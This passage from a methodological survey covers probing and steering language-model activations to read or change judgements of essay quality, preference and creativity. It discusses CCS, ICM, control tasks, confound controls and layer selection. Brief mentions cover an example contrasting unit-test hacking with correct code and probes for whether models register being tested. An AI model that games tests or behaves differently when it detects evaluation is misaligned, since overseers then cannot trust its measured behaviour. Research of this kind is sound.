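Transitivity can also fail when the judgement is reasonable. If three readers rank the essays, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. One careful reader could form the same cycle of preferences if these were their rankings for clarity, ambition and care, and they chose whichever essay won on two of the three. A method that enforces transitivity would have to change at least one of these preferences.

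In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied CCS to 16 models and measured how consistently the probes separated harmful statements, such as "Women are too emotional to lead", from paired safe ones, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In their framework, a model can be fully consistent and still accept the harmful statement in each pair. Flipping the sign of a probe would produce the same pattern, so a high consistency score does not show which values the direction represents.

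### Reading preferences from contrasting prompts

Many features fit the conditions, but the most prominent one could still be the verdict researchers want, especially if the model is prompted for it. Maiya, Liu and colleagues tested this on LLM judges in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025). They showed a model two texts and a question, such as which text is more coherent. They completed the answer once with "Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2", and saved the activation at the final token each time. They subtracted the average activation for each ending, then took the difference between the two results.

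They fitted two kinds of probe to these differences. The unsupervised probe was the first principal component, as in the simpler method of Burns and colleagues, and the supervised probe was a logistic regression trained on human labels. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters.

Three of the datasets contain human ratings of text quality. In NEWSROOM and SummEval, people rated summaries of news articles for qualities such as coherence and fluency. In HANNA, they rated short stories for qualities such as empathy, surprise and complexity. Three other datasets test common sense and have clearer answers. The task in ROCStories is to choose the sensible ending of a story. In MCTACO it is to answer questions about time, and in CaTeRS it is to decide which of two events came first.

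For every model except the smallest Qwen, the unsupervised probes agreed with the labels better than the model's own answers did, even though Maiya and colleagues had averaged those answers over both orders of the texts. Within a family, an unsupervised probe on a small model almost always did better than prompting a much larger one. Supervised probes trained on 5,000 examples improved on the unsupervised ones, and in the Gemma models they also beat fine-tuning on the same examples. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, both kinds of probe reached an F1 of about 0.8.

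Compared with the results from supervised probes of judges, this is better evidence that models form a verdict their answers distort, because PCA can't learn the raters' standard from labels. However, the models had all gone through post-training, usually including training on human preferences, so the verdict may come from the people who gave those preferences.

The results for transfer between datasets suggest what the unsupervised direction represents. These are the F1 scores for Llama 3.1 70B when Maiya and colleagues fitted a probe to one dataset and tested it on another:

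| Tested on | Supervised, fitted to text quality | Supervised, fitted to ROCStories or MCTACO | Unsupervised, fitted to any other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM | 0.63–0.65 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| SummEval | 0.63–0.66 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| HANNA | 0.62–0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70–0.71 |
| ROCStories | 0.78–0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 |
| MCTACO | 0.67–0.79 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| CaTeRS | 0.62–0.75 | 0.76–0.77 | 0.78 |

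The training dataset made almost no difference to the unsupervised probes. Most pairs of their directions had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.7. A direction that works equally well for choosing a sensible ending and for choosing the more surprising story can't be specific to surprise. It more likely tracks whether the answer at the end of the prompt matches the one the model favours. The question in the prompt then determines whether that answer concerns coherence, surprise or the order of events.

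Supervised probes trained on human ratings of summaries and stories transferred worse to other ratings of text quality than those trained on ROCStories or MCTACO, which have nothing to do with quality. Maiya and colleagues suggest that training on labels makes a probe rely less on the features of judgement that all the tasks share. Label noise may also contribute. Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 numbers per activation, so a logistic regression can fit 5,000 labels perfectly, including the errors. On ROCStories and MCTACO, the labels mostly match the model's own choice, which leaves few errors to fit. But label noise would not obviously explain why supervised probes trained on CaTeRS, which also has factual answers, transferred poorly.

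Maiya and colleagues also checked whether the models use these directions. They removed a probe's direction from the last token's activation at every layer while the model compared MT-Bench answers. The F1 of the model's own choices changed by at most 0.03, and the largest changes were improvements. One explanation they offer is that the probes read the activation after "Choice 1" or "Choice 2" is in the text. The direction may represent the model's assessment of an answer it has just read, and the model might not use that assessment to choose an answer.

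### Labels that predict one another

A different approach searches for labels first and then trains a model on them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their version internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It chooses labels y for texts x so as to maximise

α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled texts) − (number of contradictions).

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how well a pretrained model can predict each label given the others. It is high when the labels follow a pattern the model can recognise. The search starts from a few random labels, usually eight. It then labels one text at a time, correcting contradictions and sometimes revising earlier labels.

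Wen and colleagues illustrate the method with two pairs of opposite claims. One pair says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the reverse. The other compares hacking unit tests with writing correct code in the same way. The rule against contradictions requires one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. Mutual predictability favours the one in which honesty and correct code are both more harmless, because the model can infer each of these labels from the other. The opposite labelling is just as consistent, so the method relies on the model's understanding of the word "harmless" to choose between them.

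They tested ICM on claims from TruthfulQA, on solutions to maths problems from GSM8K, and on pairs of chatbot answers from Alpaca. For Alpaca, the model had to decide whether one answer was more helpful and harmless than the other. These are the accuracies after fine-tuning Llama models on each set of labels, with a CCS probe for comparison:

| Labels used for training | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Alpaca |
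|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 92.0% | 78.1% | – |
| One human label per pair | – | – | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o's labels | 81.9% | 75.1% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 90.9% | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| None (CCS probe) | 63.0% | 67.0% | 53.0% |

CCS was barely better than guessing on Alpaca, even though Wen and colleagues reported results for its best layer and the better of its two signs. Comparing it with ICM somewhat favours ICM, which fine-tunes the model, while CCS fits only a linear probe. ICM's lead over human labels on Alpaca is less certain, because the test set has 933 pairs and each accuracy therefore has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points from the choice of pairs alone.

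On Alpaca, the search needed the rule that "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A". Without it, the search almost always gave every comparison the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA.

In another test, Wen and colleagues replaced ICM's labels with reference labels, adding random errors to match the accuracy of ICM's. Models learned less from these labels than from ICM's. ICM's errors seem to follow the model's own understanding of the task, which makes them easier to learn but also harder to notice. For example, if the model rates longer answers as more helpful, ICM will consistently label them that way.

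ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues designed an impossible task. They invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. A less artificial standard could cause the same failure. If most published reviews favour ambition, reviewers who value care more have an unusual standard, and a prompt that asks for the "better" paper doesn't describe it. Without labels, the researcher would have to describe that standard in the prompt.

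In their stress test, Canavan and colleagues used a substitute for ICM that takes less compute, in which a model labels examples and then labels them again with the first labels in its prompt. They report that Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found its labels about as accurate as ICM's. The substitute was among the methods that did not reliably handle competing features, imbalanced data or claims without an agreed answer, and ICM may well have the same weaknesses.

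### What agreement with raters can show

Researchers turned to these methods because human labels can be wrong, but still used human labels to evaluate them. As with Cronbach and Meehl's rigidity test, agreement shows only that a direction's scores and the human ratings reflect something in common, which could be quality, length or a shared taste.

Agreement also can't show how accurate either side is. Suppose every comparison has a correct answer, the raters' labels are right with probability r, the direction is right with probability d, and their errors are independent. They then agree with probability

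rd + (1 − r)(1 − d).

The 68% agreement on Alpaca could mean that the labels are always right and the direction is right 68% of the time, or the reverse, or that both are right 80% of the time. A bias that the raters and the direction share would raise their agreement without making either more accurate.

The same problem affects moral judgements. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei tested ICM on three moral benchmarks because reliable labels for moral questions are hard to obtain, and reported that it outperformed pretrained models and chatbots. If the benchmark labels favour one moral framework, a higher score shows that ICM's answers fit that framework more closely, but not necessarily that its moral judgement is better.

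Human judgement also enters "unsupervised" methods in less visible ways. Researchers choose the sign of the direction, the layer and the wording of the question, often by checking which choice matches existing labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes a related distinction, calling the search for coherent labels unsupervised but the full training pipeline semi-supervised. Even a model without preference training has been trained on many human reviews.

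Wen and colleagues showed that ICM could outperform people in one case, deciding which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human raters were about 60% accurate, while a model trained on ICM's labels was about 80% accurate, roughly the same as one trained on the correct answers. The comparison was possible because the bloggers had stated their own gender, so the correct answers did not come from the raters. For helpfulness, however, the reference labels were the majority vote of four human raters, so every disagreement with the majority counted as the model's mistake.

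## Testing a direction when there is no answer key

When the only labels come from raters, no single accuracy figure can show what a direction tracks, but researchers can still rule out particular explanations. Suppose a probe's scores correlate at 0.6 with raters' quality scores on new essays. The probe may be tracking quality, but it may also be tracking length, topic, fluent prose, the wording of the prompt or a quirk of these raters. Researchers need a different test to rule out each of these alternatives.

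### What the text alone predicts

The easiest test is to train a simple classifier or regression on the same essays and scores without the language model, using only each essay's length and words. If this baseline also reaches the probe's 0.6, the probe's result gives no reason to think that the language model represents quality.

Several studies used the same 400 prompts to score probes for whether a model registers that it is being tested. Noël trained a classifier on these prompts using only word features, and it separated the tests from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 when the labels were shuffled. Words like "choice" and "would" predicted a test, while "write" and "message" predicted an ordinary request. Length alone reached 0.595. A high score on this set is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything beyond prompt format. The result does not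 show that the classifier is better than the probes, because only the classifier had trained on labels from these prompts.

The comparison can also be unfair to the text-only baseline. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, predicted when an LLM judge would mark an answer down because of a surface cue, such as a note that other reviewers disliked it. A linear predictor using the judge's activations had an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.82 on three benchmarks it had not been trained on. A language model that read only the text reached about 0.63, but it had not been trained on the task, so part of the gap may come from training rather than the activations.

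A text-only baseline also has to be simple to be informative. A model computes its activations from the text, so a powerful enough text classifier could match any probe. Beating a simple baseline rules out only that baseline's features as explanations for the probe's performance.

### Control tasks

A probe with thousands of weights may succeed because it can learn almost anything from the activations. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on a task that only memorisation can solve. They were studying whether ELMo, an early language model, represents parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. They called the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task "selectivity":

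| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real labels the four probes look the same, but the large network could have scored nearly as well by memorising words.

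Selectivity also changed which layer looked best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, so the probe relies on it more there. The layer from which a probe best predicts essay scores could likewise just be the one where essay length is easiest to read.

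Later work found problems with control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they are unlike language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran a control task on a model with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially, so accuracy on random labels depends on the activations as well as the probe.

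A probe can be highly selective without tracking quality. For example, a probe that tracked only essay length would predict real quality scores well and random ones badly, which would give it high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property.

The original design doesn't carry over to essays either, because it relies on the same words recurring in new text. If every essay got its own random score, any probe would be at chance on new essays. A more useful control preserves a known shortcut and removes the other patterns a probe could learn. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control on probes that predict success or failure from a model's internal states. Because a state's position in the text already predicts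 success, the control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

For essays, researchers could group the texts into narrow length bands and shuffle the scores within each band. A probe trained on the shuffled scores can learn only what length predicts, so the gap between its performance and the real probe's measures what the real probe learns beyond length. For journal rankings, they could give each journal a random label and test how well a classifier predicts that label for new papers from the same journals. The classifier's accuracy would measure how far recognising the journal could explain McCoubrey and colleagues' results.

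Directions fitted by the difference of means need another version of the control, because they aren't fitted to the texts used for scoring. Noël took the contrast pairs behind some published directions for test awareness and randomly swapped the two sides within pairs before averaging. The resulting directions contain no information about testing, but they reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, so a control score of 0.5 would have been far too lenient. They can score this high because the two groups of prompts differ in so many ways that even a random direction picks up some of the difference, and because the published score uses whichever layer separates the groups best.

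### Holding length fixed

Suppose that the essay probe correlates at 0.6 with the ratings, length correlates at 0.5 with the ratings, and length correlates at 0.7 with the probe. If length were the only thing that the probe and the raters had in common, we would expect the probe and the ratings to correlate at 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The partial correlation measures what remains once length is held fixed:

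(0.6 − 0.5 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.25 / 0.62 = 0.40.

So the probe tracks something besides length that raters reward. Length alone explains 25% of the variation in the ratings, and adding the probe raises this to 37%. But with only 100 essays, the 95% interval for the partial correlation is wide, from about 0.22 to 0.56.

The formula assumes straight-line relationships, but raters may reward the step from 100 to 300 words much more than the step from 700 to 900. Matching avoids this assumption. Researchers pair essays that answer the same question at nearly the same length but have different scores, then count how often the probe ranks the higher-scored essay first. If the scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.6 means the probe orders 70% of random pairs correctly, and a partial correlation of 0.40 means it orders 63% of length-matched pairs correctly. Pairing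 essays on the same question also controls for topic, to the extent that the question determines it. Very long and very short essays often have no match.

Unlike word counts, most confounds are measured with error, and controlling for a noisy measure removes only part of the confound. Suppose the confound with correlations of 0.5 and 0.7 is fluency, scored by raters with a reliability of 0.8. Correcting for the measurement error raises those correlations to 0.56 and 0.78 and lowers the partial correlation from 0.40 to 0.31.

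### When the confound may be part of the concept

Controlling for length is uncontroversial when a probe measures truth, because "Paris is in France" is true however many words surround it. But in an essay, reasons and examples take space. If developing them at length is part of what makes an essay good, controlling for length removes some of the quality along with the padding. The 0.40 then measures something closer to quality for a given number of words, and the original 0.6 may be the better estimate of how well the probe tracks quality.

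No statistical test can determine which of these figures is right, because calling length a confound depends on a view of what quality is. An exam board that rewards full development and an editor who rewards concision could reasonably disagree about the same probe. Researchers can at least state their view before fitting the probe and report both correlations.

Researchers can also test whether a probe tracks development or just length by adding a paragraph to each of two copies of an essay. The paragraphs are equally long, but the first repeats an earlier point and the second gives a relevant new reason. A probe that tracks development should score the second copy higher, while a probe that tracks length should score both copies equally.

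Studies of bias in LLM judges involve the same choice. Xu and colleagues define bias as a change in score when an answer's factual and logical content stays the same. When they added a note such as "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful", Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score by an average of 1.56 points out of ten. But earlier reviewers' opinions are evidence about an answer, and a person without time to check it might sensibly lower the score too. Xu and colleagues also treat an added academic-style citation as irrelevant to quality. That is right if the citation is invented, but a genuine one can matter a great deal for rigour because it lets readers check the claim.

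People confirmed that rated quality stayed the same after the two edits that rewrote an answer's prose. This is a sensible check, but it makes the raters' view of quality the standard for what counts as bias.

### New raters and new genres

Testing the same direction on a second panel's scores can show that it doesn't just reflect the first panel's quirks. If the correlation falls, researchers need to compare it with the new panel's noise ceiling before concluding that the direction is at fault. If the correlation stays high, the direction may still reflect a taste that both panels share, such as a taste for fashionable prose. The test is stronger if the second panel is likely to have different tastes, for example because its members are teachers from another country.

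LLM judges are cheap and consistent, but agreement among them can't replace a second human panel, because it can come from similar training. Huang, Liu and colleagues tried to validate a rubric for emotional-support conversations without relying on human ratings, since human agreement on such conversations levels off at a correlation of about 0.45. They report correlations of 0.47 to 0.63 for judges from five model families and about 0.84 for the five combined. On conversations with human ratings, the correlation between judges and people was only about 0.40, and a measure that handles tied scores better gave 0.15. They say that their checks do not replace a human pilot with the same rubric.

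Another of their checks is more promising for probes. They constructed artificial examples that theory ranks in advance, and the rubric's scores matched 13 of the 16 predictions. Someone testing an essay probe could take a good essay, delete its evidence, then shuffle its paragraphs as well, and check that the probe's score falls after each change. The expected order depends on a view of what makes an essay good, but not on how consistently a panel applies that view.

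Testing a direction on a different genre can show whether it depends on the vocabulary of the original one. A direction found in school essays, for example, may fail on short stories but still be right for essays, since good essays and good stories may have little in common. A direction that transfers everywhere, like the one Maiya and colleagues found, probably tracks something much more general than quality.

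### Separating quality from fluency and sentiment

To find out whether a direction is specific to its concept, researchers need directions for neighbouring concepts. Raters could score the same essays separately for quality, fluency and positive tone. Researchers could then fit a probe to each set of scores and test every probe on all three sets. The quality probe should predict quality scores better than the fluency and tone probes do.

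Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, made this comparison for a different kind of rating, in which models rated their own states. They fitted probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models. During conversations, they asked each model questions such as how happy it was, from 0 to 9. Of the 32 ratings (four states in each of eight models), 9 were most strongly associated with the probe for the same state, about as many as the 8 expected from picking a probe at random. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating rose by 0.77 for each standard deviation rise in the interest probe, but by only 0.10 for the same rise in the wellbeing probe.

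The four directions had a typical absolute cosine similarity of only 0.26, so they were not near-copies of one another. Different directions can therefore all predict the same rating, and a quality probe that correlates with quality scores could be one of several that do so equally well.

Deliberately edited texts give a sharper test for rigour. The test starts with a valid proof in fluent English and adds three edited versions: one with a broken step, one in clumsy English, and one with both faults. A rigour direction should separate the valid versions from the broken ones and give nearly the same score to the fluent and clumsy versions. If it does the reverse, it tracks fluency, even if it predicts raters' rigour scores well on ordinary papers.

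### Changing the prompt

A direction also depends on how the researcher words the prompts, as Noël found by comparing 36 pairs of wordings. With one pair of wordings, a single task gave almost the same direction as the full set of tasks (cosine similarity 0.9925), so adding tasks could not have revealed the dependence on wording.

Noël then asked how much of the variation in the probes' scores came from the models that the scores were supposed to describe. The method, generalizability theory, comes from work by Cronbach and others on psychological tests. It splits the variation in a measurement among the things that differ between measurements, here the model, the wording and the tasks. For four sizes of Qwen2.5, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variation. The reliability of a comparison between models, using k pairs of wordings and n sets of tasks, is

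σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × wording)/k + σ²(model × task)/n + σ²(rest)/(kn)].

The "model × wording" term is large when different wordings rank the models in different orders. With one pair of wordings and one set of tasks, the reliability was 0.018. It would rise to only 0.021 with unlimited tasks, but to 0.541 with unlimited wordings. If models differ as much as published results suggest, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about nine pairs of wordings.

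The probe's score correlated positively with model size for 21 of the 36 pairs and negatively for 15. Each wording has its own fairly stable trend, since the trends for the 36 wordings correlated at 0.78 when Noël repeated the analysis on separate halves of the scoring prompts. The exact percentages are less certain, because they rest on only four models and could partly reflect noise. In two other model families, the reliability was also far below 0.80 but varied a good deal.

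The same analysis can be applied to essays instead of models. Researchers could derive directions from several wordings, such as "Is this a good essay?" and "Would an examiner give this a high mark?", and check whether the directions rank the essays similarly. If the scores from any two wordings correlate at 0.3, averaging over ten wordings gives a reliability of 3/3.7 = 0.81, by the same Spearman–Brown formula used for raters. Even a reliable average could fail to measure quality, because all ten directions might track essay length.

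Asking a model for a rating can change what a probe detects. Martorell and Bianchi compared a probe's scores at the start of a model's answer to a rating question with its scores at the start of an ordinary reply at the same point in the conversation. The rating question moved the score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as much. Where the probe and the rating were clearly related, the probe explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings when read after the question, but only 2.0% when read before it. A probe for essay quality may therefore give different results on an essay alone and on an essay followed by "Rate this essay".

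### Choosing the layer

Researchers usually try every layer and report the best. If they choose the layer using the same texts they use for evaluation, luck inflates the result. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3 at every layer. With 100 evaluation texts, the measured correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.09. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so testing dozens of layers amounts to fewer independent tries. Noël put the effective number of tries between 4 and about 45 for the models in one published study. With that many tries, the best layer's measured correlation would average between 0.39 and 0.50, even though its true correlation is 0.3.

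Choosing a probe's layer on the same texts used to test it inflates the results, and so does choosing the attention head, token position or penalty that way. Researchers can avoid this by using separate sets of texts to fit the probe, choose the layer and run the final test. Martorell and Bianchi chose each layer on 40 texts written for that purpose and then analysed separate conversations. When there are too few texts to split, researchers can shuffle the scores many times and repeat the whole procedure after each shuffle, including the choice of layer, as Huang, Wang and Hsieh did with their 75 English-test answers.

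The best layer is also often uncertain. When Noël resampled the texts, the peak typically moved across 26% of a model's layers, and in one case across 83%. A peak at layer 17 is therefore weak evidence that the model represents quality at that layer.

Rules for choosing layers need testing too, even when they seem sensible. An early version of Noël's paper recommended leaving out the first and last layers. A later test on new wordings, with the prediction fixed in advance, estimated that the effect on reliability was between −0.28 and +0.24, and Noël withdrew the recommendation.

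### Changing the model's verdict

Even a direction that passes all these tests may not affect the model's own judgement. To test this, researchers add or remove the direction while the model judges an unchanged text, and see whether its judgement changes.

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) did this in five models. They gave the models prompts in pairs, one that deserved a high rating and one that deserved a low rating, and averaged the differences in activations. They then added the resulting direction while the model rated something else. One direction came from ratings of grammar, and they used it on ratings of whether one sentence follows from another. Another came from yes-or-no judgements of whether two sentences mean the same, and they used it on ratings of the same property from 1 to 5:

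| Model | Does it follow? Before and after adding the grammar direction | Same meaning? Before and after adding the yes-or-no direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.75 → 4.94 | 2.86 → 2.08 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.87 → 4.96 | 2.94 → 3.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.32 → 4.98 | 3.04 → 3.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.27 → 4.21 | 3.40 → 2.74 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.36 → 4.94 | 3.71 → 3.70 |

The grammar direction also pushed Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of chatbot answers to 4.99. Random directions of the same size did not have this effect. In Gemma-3-12B, all ten sets of random directions lowered the ratings in both comparisons tested. The effect therefore depends on which direction is used, but the one used here is clearly not a direction for grammar.

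Feldhus and colleagues conclude that models form a general verdict, which later components convert into the requested format. A simpler explanation is that the direction just favours high numbers, which would explain why it works for any question with a 1-to-5 answer, and why a direction derived from yes-or-no answers fails on numerical ones.

The paper's strongest evidence that the activations carry a general verdict, and not just the answer "5", comes from Qwen2.5-7B. Activations were copied from a prompt that produced a rating of 5 into a prompt that produced a negative yes-or-no verdict. On four of the five tasks, including preferences between chatbot answers, the verdict became positive in at least 99% of cases, and the model never answered "5". In the other four models, this worked in only 5% to 41% of cases on the chatbot task, so the evidence for a general verdict is good for Qwen2.5-7B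 but weak for the rest.

A simpler check is to reverse the scale. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) keeps a steering direction fixed and changes what each answer label means. For essays, researchers could tell the model that 1 is the best score and 5 the worst. Adding a quality direction should then lower the number, while a direction that makes high numbers more likely would still raise it.

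Xu and colleagues fitted a direction to the difference between an answer with a harmful surface cue and the same answer without it. Adding the direction lowered the scores of clean answers, and subtracting it brought the scores of affected answers back towards normal. Random directions of equal size had at most a tenth of the effect. Directions from other kinds of cue had less than half the effect of the matching direction, but about three to four times that of a random one. This suggests that the directions are partly specific to each kind of cue and partly shared across them.

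These effects are larger than in a typical case, because the researchers fitted the directions to answers whose scores had clearly dropped and tuned the strength for a large shift. They also caution that changing a score through a direction does not show that the judge normally uses that direction. An LLM judge's verdict can be changed through directions for other reviewers' opinions or the author's stated identity, so in a test of a quality probe, a changed verdict is not evidence that the direction represents quality.

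Removing a direction also needs controls, because general damage to a model can ruin its judgements too. When Feldhus and colleagues switched off the components that Gemma-3-12B used for judging, its accuracy on clinical knowledge questions fell from 79% to 18%, whereas switching off the same number of random components lowered it to about 56%. In the other four models, removing the judging components mostly did less damage to knowledge than removing random ones. If removing a direction changes nothing, as Maiya and colleagues found, the model may not use that direction, or it may have the same information elsewhere.

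### What passing the tests would show

The tests support different claims, and most of the stronger ones require the weaker ones first:

| Tests passed | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| Predicts scores on new texts better than a probe trained on shuffled scores, with the layer chosen on other texts | The activations predict these raters' scores for texts like these |
| The above, plus a text-only baseline and pairs matched for length and topic | The prediction does not depend only on the surface features tested |
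| The above, plus new raters and genres | The direction tracks something that several groups reward in several kinds of text |
| The above, plus separation from fluency and sentiment, and several prompts | The direction tracks something more specific than polish or approval, and quality in the stated sense is the best available explanation |
| Adding and removing the direction, with random directions, a reversed scale and an unrelated task as controls, but none of the tests above | The model's verdict can depend on this direction, whatever it represents |
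| All of the above | The model's verdict depends partly on a direction that tracks quality as these groups of raters understand it |

A direction that fails one test can still support a narrower claim. If it passes every test except the one with new raters, it tracks the first panel's standard, which may be all an exam board wants. If it predicts scores and changes verdicts but works no better for quality than for fluency, we can say only that it tracks a generally favourable judgement.

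Even the last row does not show that the highest-scoring texts are the best, because the evidence for it still comes from raters. Researchers can make a stronger claim about rigour when they plant the errors themselves. If a direction ranks valid proofs above versions with one broken step, whether the prose is fluent or clumsy, it detects errors of that kind, even if every rater missed them.

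## Steering text towards creativity and quality

Steering a model that writes changes the text itself, so people can read the result and say whether it has improved, whereas steering a model that judges changes only its verdict. Three studies tried steering the writing model towards creativity. All of them built their vectors without human ratings, starting from rewritten story prompts, a word game with a computed score, and a set of personas.

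### A vector from rewritten story prompts

In *Steering Large Language Models to Evaluate and Amplify Creativity* (2024), Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues made an early attempt to steer text towards creativity, using Llama 3 8B. They took 500 prompts from a public collection of story ideas and had GPT-4o write an uncreative version of each. Their direction is the difference between the two sets' mean activations at layer 8, rescaled to length 1. To steer the model, they added three times this direction to its activations as it wrote, having chosen the multiplier by hand. They also scored stories by averaging the cosine similarity between the direction and each token's activation.

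They published five of the pairs, which in shortened form are:

| Creative prompt | Uncreative version |
|---|---|
| A space tanker crashes and spills its cargo | The tanker delivers its cargo without incident |
| A story that starts or ends with a line about having no time to explain | The same, but everything goes as planned |
| A narrator who some days thinks he is dying | A narrator who some days thinks he is tired |
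| An interrogation in *The Lord of the Rings* | The same, but nobody reveals anything interesting |
| People on a beach who are angry about visitors in their sacred waters | People on a beach who don't mind the visitors |

In every pair, GPT-4o removed danger, conflict or surprise. That makes a story less eventful, but not necessarily less creative. A writer could tell an original story about a tanker that arrives on time, or a stale one about the crash. Four of the five uncreative versions are also longer than the originals, and three include an explicit request for a story in which nothing much happens. The direction may therefore represent eventfulness, or the absence of a request for dullness, more than creativity.

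A published example of steered text fits this reading. The prompt asks for a story about survivors who follow the advice of a Magic Eight Ball, "but nothing particularly significant happens". Without steering, the model ends by asking the user what the ball might signify, while with steering it writes a scene in which a grizzled leader asks the ball whether the group will find salvation. The steered version is much more of a story, but it ignores the instruction that nothing significant should happen.

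Researchers could separate the effect of creativity from that of dramatic events by writing four versions of each prompt. In a story about a tanker, for example, the tanker would either crash or arrive safely, and the prompt would ask for either a routine news report or a story from the cargo's point of view. A creativity direction should distinguish the two ways of telling the story whether or not the tanker crashes.

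Olson and colleagues conclude that the model "can accurately track how creative a given story is", but their experiments don't test this. On new prompts, creative versions led to higher scores than uncreative ones. However, GPT-4o made those uncreative versions in the same way as the ones used to define the direction, so this shows only that the direction generalises to more prompts of the same kind. Adding the direction also raised the scores for uncreative prompts, but this is nearly circular because adding a vector to an activation generally makes the activation more similar to that vector. Neither comparison correlates the score with people's ratings of individual stories.

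The only human evaluation compared stories written from the same uncreative prompt with and without steering. Llama 3 8B was poor at telling which story was more creative, while Llama 3 70B did about as well as a human rater, with agreement above 70%. Steering probably made the stories seem more creative, at least compared with stories meant to be dull. But there was only one human rater, as later researchers pointed out, and the comparison didn't include stories written by simply asking the model to be creative.

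### Word distance and human ratings

Those later researchers were Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), who in *CreativityNeuro* compared activation steering with a method that edits a model's weights. They began with the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns as different from one another as possible. The score uses the first seven valid words and needs no rater:

score = 100 × average of (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)) over all pairs of words,

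where vᵢ is a vector for word i that reflects which other words it tends to occur with. "Dog, cat, horse" scores low and "dog, gravity, invoice" scores high.

For activation steering, each model produced many word lists, and the steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring quarters of the lists. Weight editing used short prompts, including creative ones such as "Surprise me" and others such as "Be precise". It estimated each weight's importance from its size and the size of the activations it multiplies, then enlarged the weights that were important for the creative prompts but not for the others.

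They tested six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and compared the scores with those of 9,297 people:

| Method | Average human percentile |
|---|---|
| Weight editing | 94.1 |
| Steering, vector from scored word lists | 93.9 |
| Prompting with creative examples | 87.9 |
| Steering, vector from creative and non-creative prompts | 87.8 |

The gap of 0.2 between weight editing and the better steering vector means little because, for most models, Schapiro and colleagues kept the best-scoring of 96 weight-editing settings on this same task, and they tuned steering on it too. The difference between the two steering vectors is more informative, since steering beat prompting only when the researchers had fitted the vector to the same score they used to evaluate it.

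They next recruited 720 people to rate answers to two more open-ended tasks. The Alternative Uses Test asks for unusual uses of a brick, a paperclip or a fork. The Task Task asks for a new game-show challenge. The effects below are for weight editing, averaged over the six models. They are in standard deviations, after adjustment for how each person used the scale:

| Task | Rating | Effect of weight editing |
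|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses Test | Originality | 0.36 |
| Alternative Uses Test | Surprise | 0.43 |
| Task Task | Originality | 0.40 |
| Task Task | Creativity | 0.24 |

These effects are modest. If 0.40 applies to single ratings, a randomly chosen answer from an edited model would get a higher rating than one from the original model about 61% of the time. Activation steering, which had matched weight editing on the word lists, did not reliably improve the human ratings.

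The contrast suggests that the steering vector represents something like "choose words from unrelated topics". That is enough to score well on the word task, but a good unusual use for a brick also has to work. Steering reduced the average similarity between each model's answers to the Alternative Uses Test, computed from text embeddings, by 6.6%, compared with 2.4% for weight editing. But unlike weight editing, steering did not reliably make the answers seem more original to people.

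Schapiro and colleagues take the result as evidence that editing weights generalises better than steering activations, but the two methods also learned from different material. The steering vector came from word lists, while the weight edits came from word lists and from prompts about stories, problems and ideas. One of these prompts asks for unusual uses for a brick, so the Alternative Uses Test was not new to any model whose best setting came from those prompts. To isolate the effect of the method, they would need human ratings of answers steered with a vector from the same prompts.

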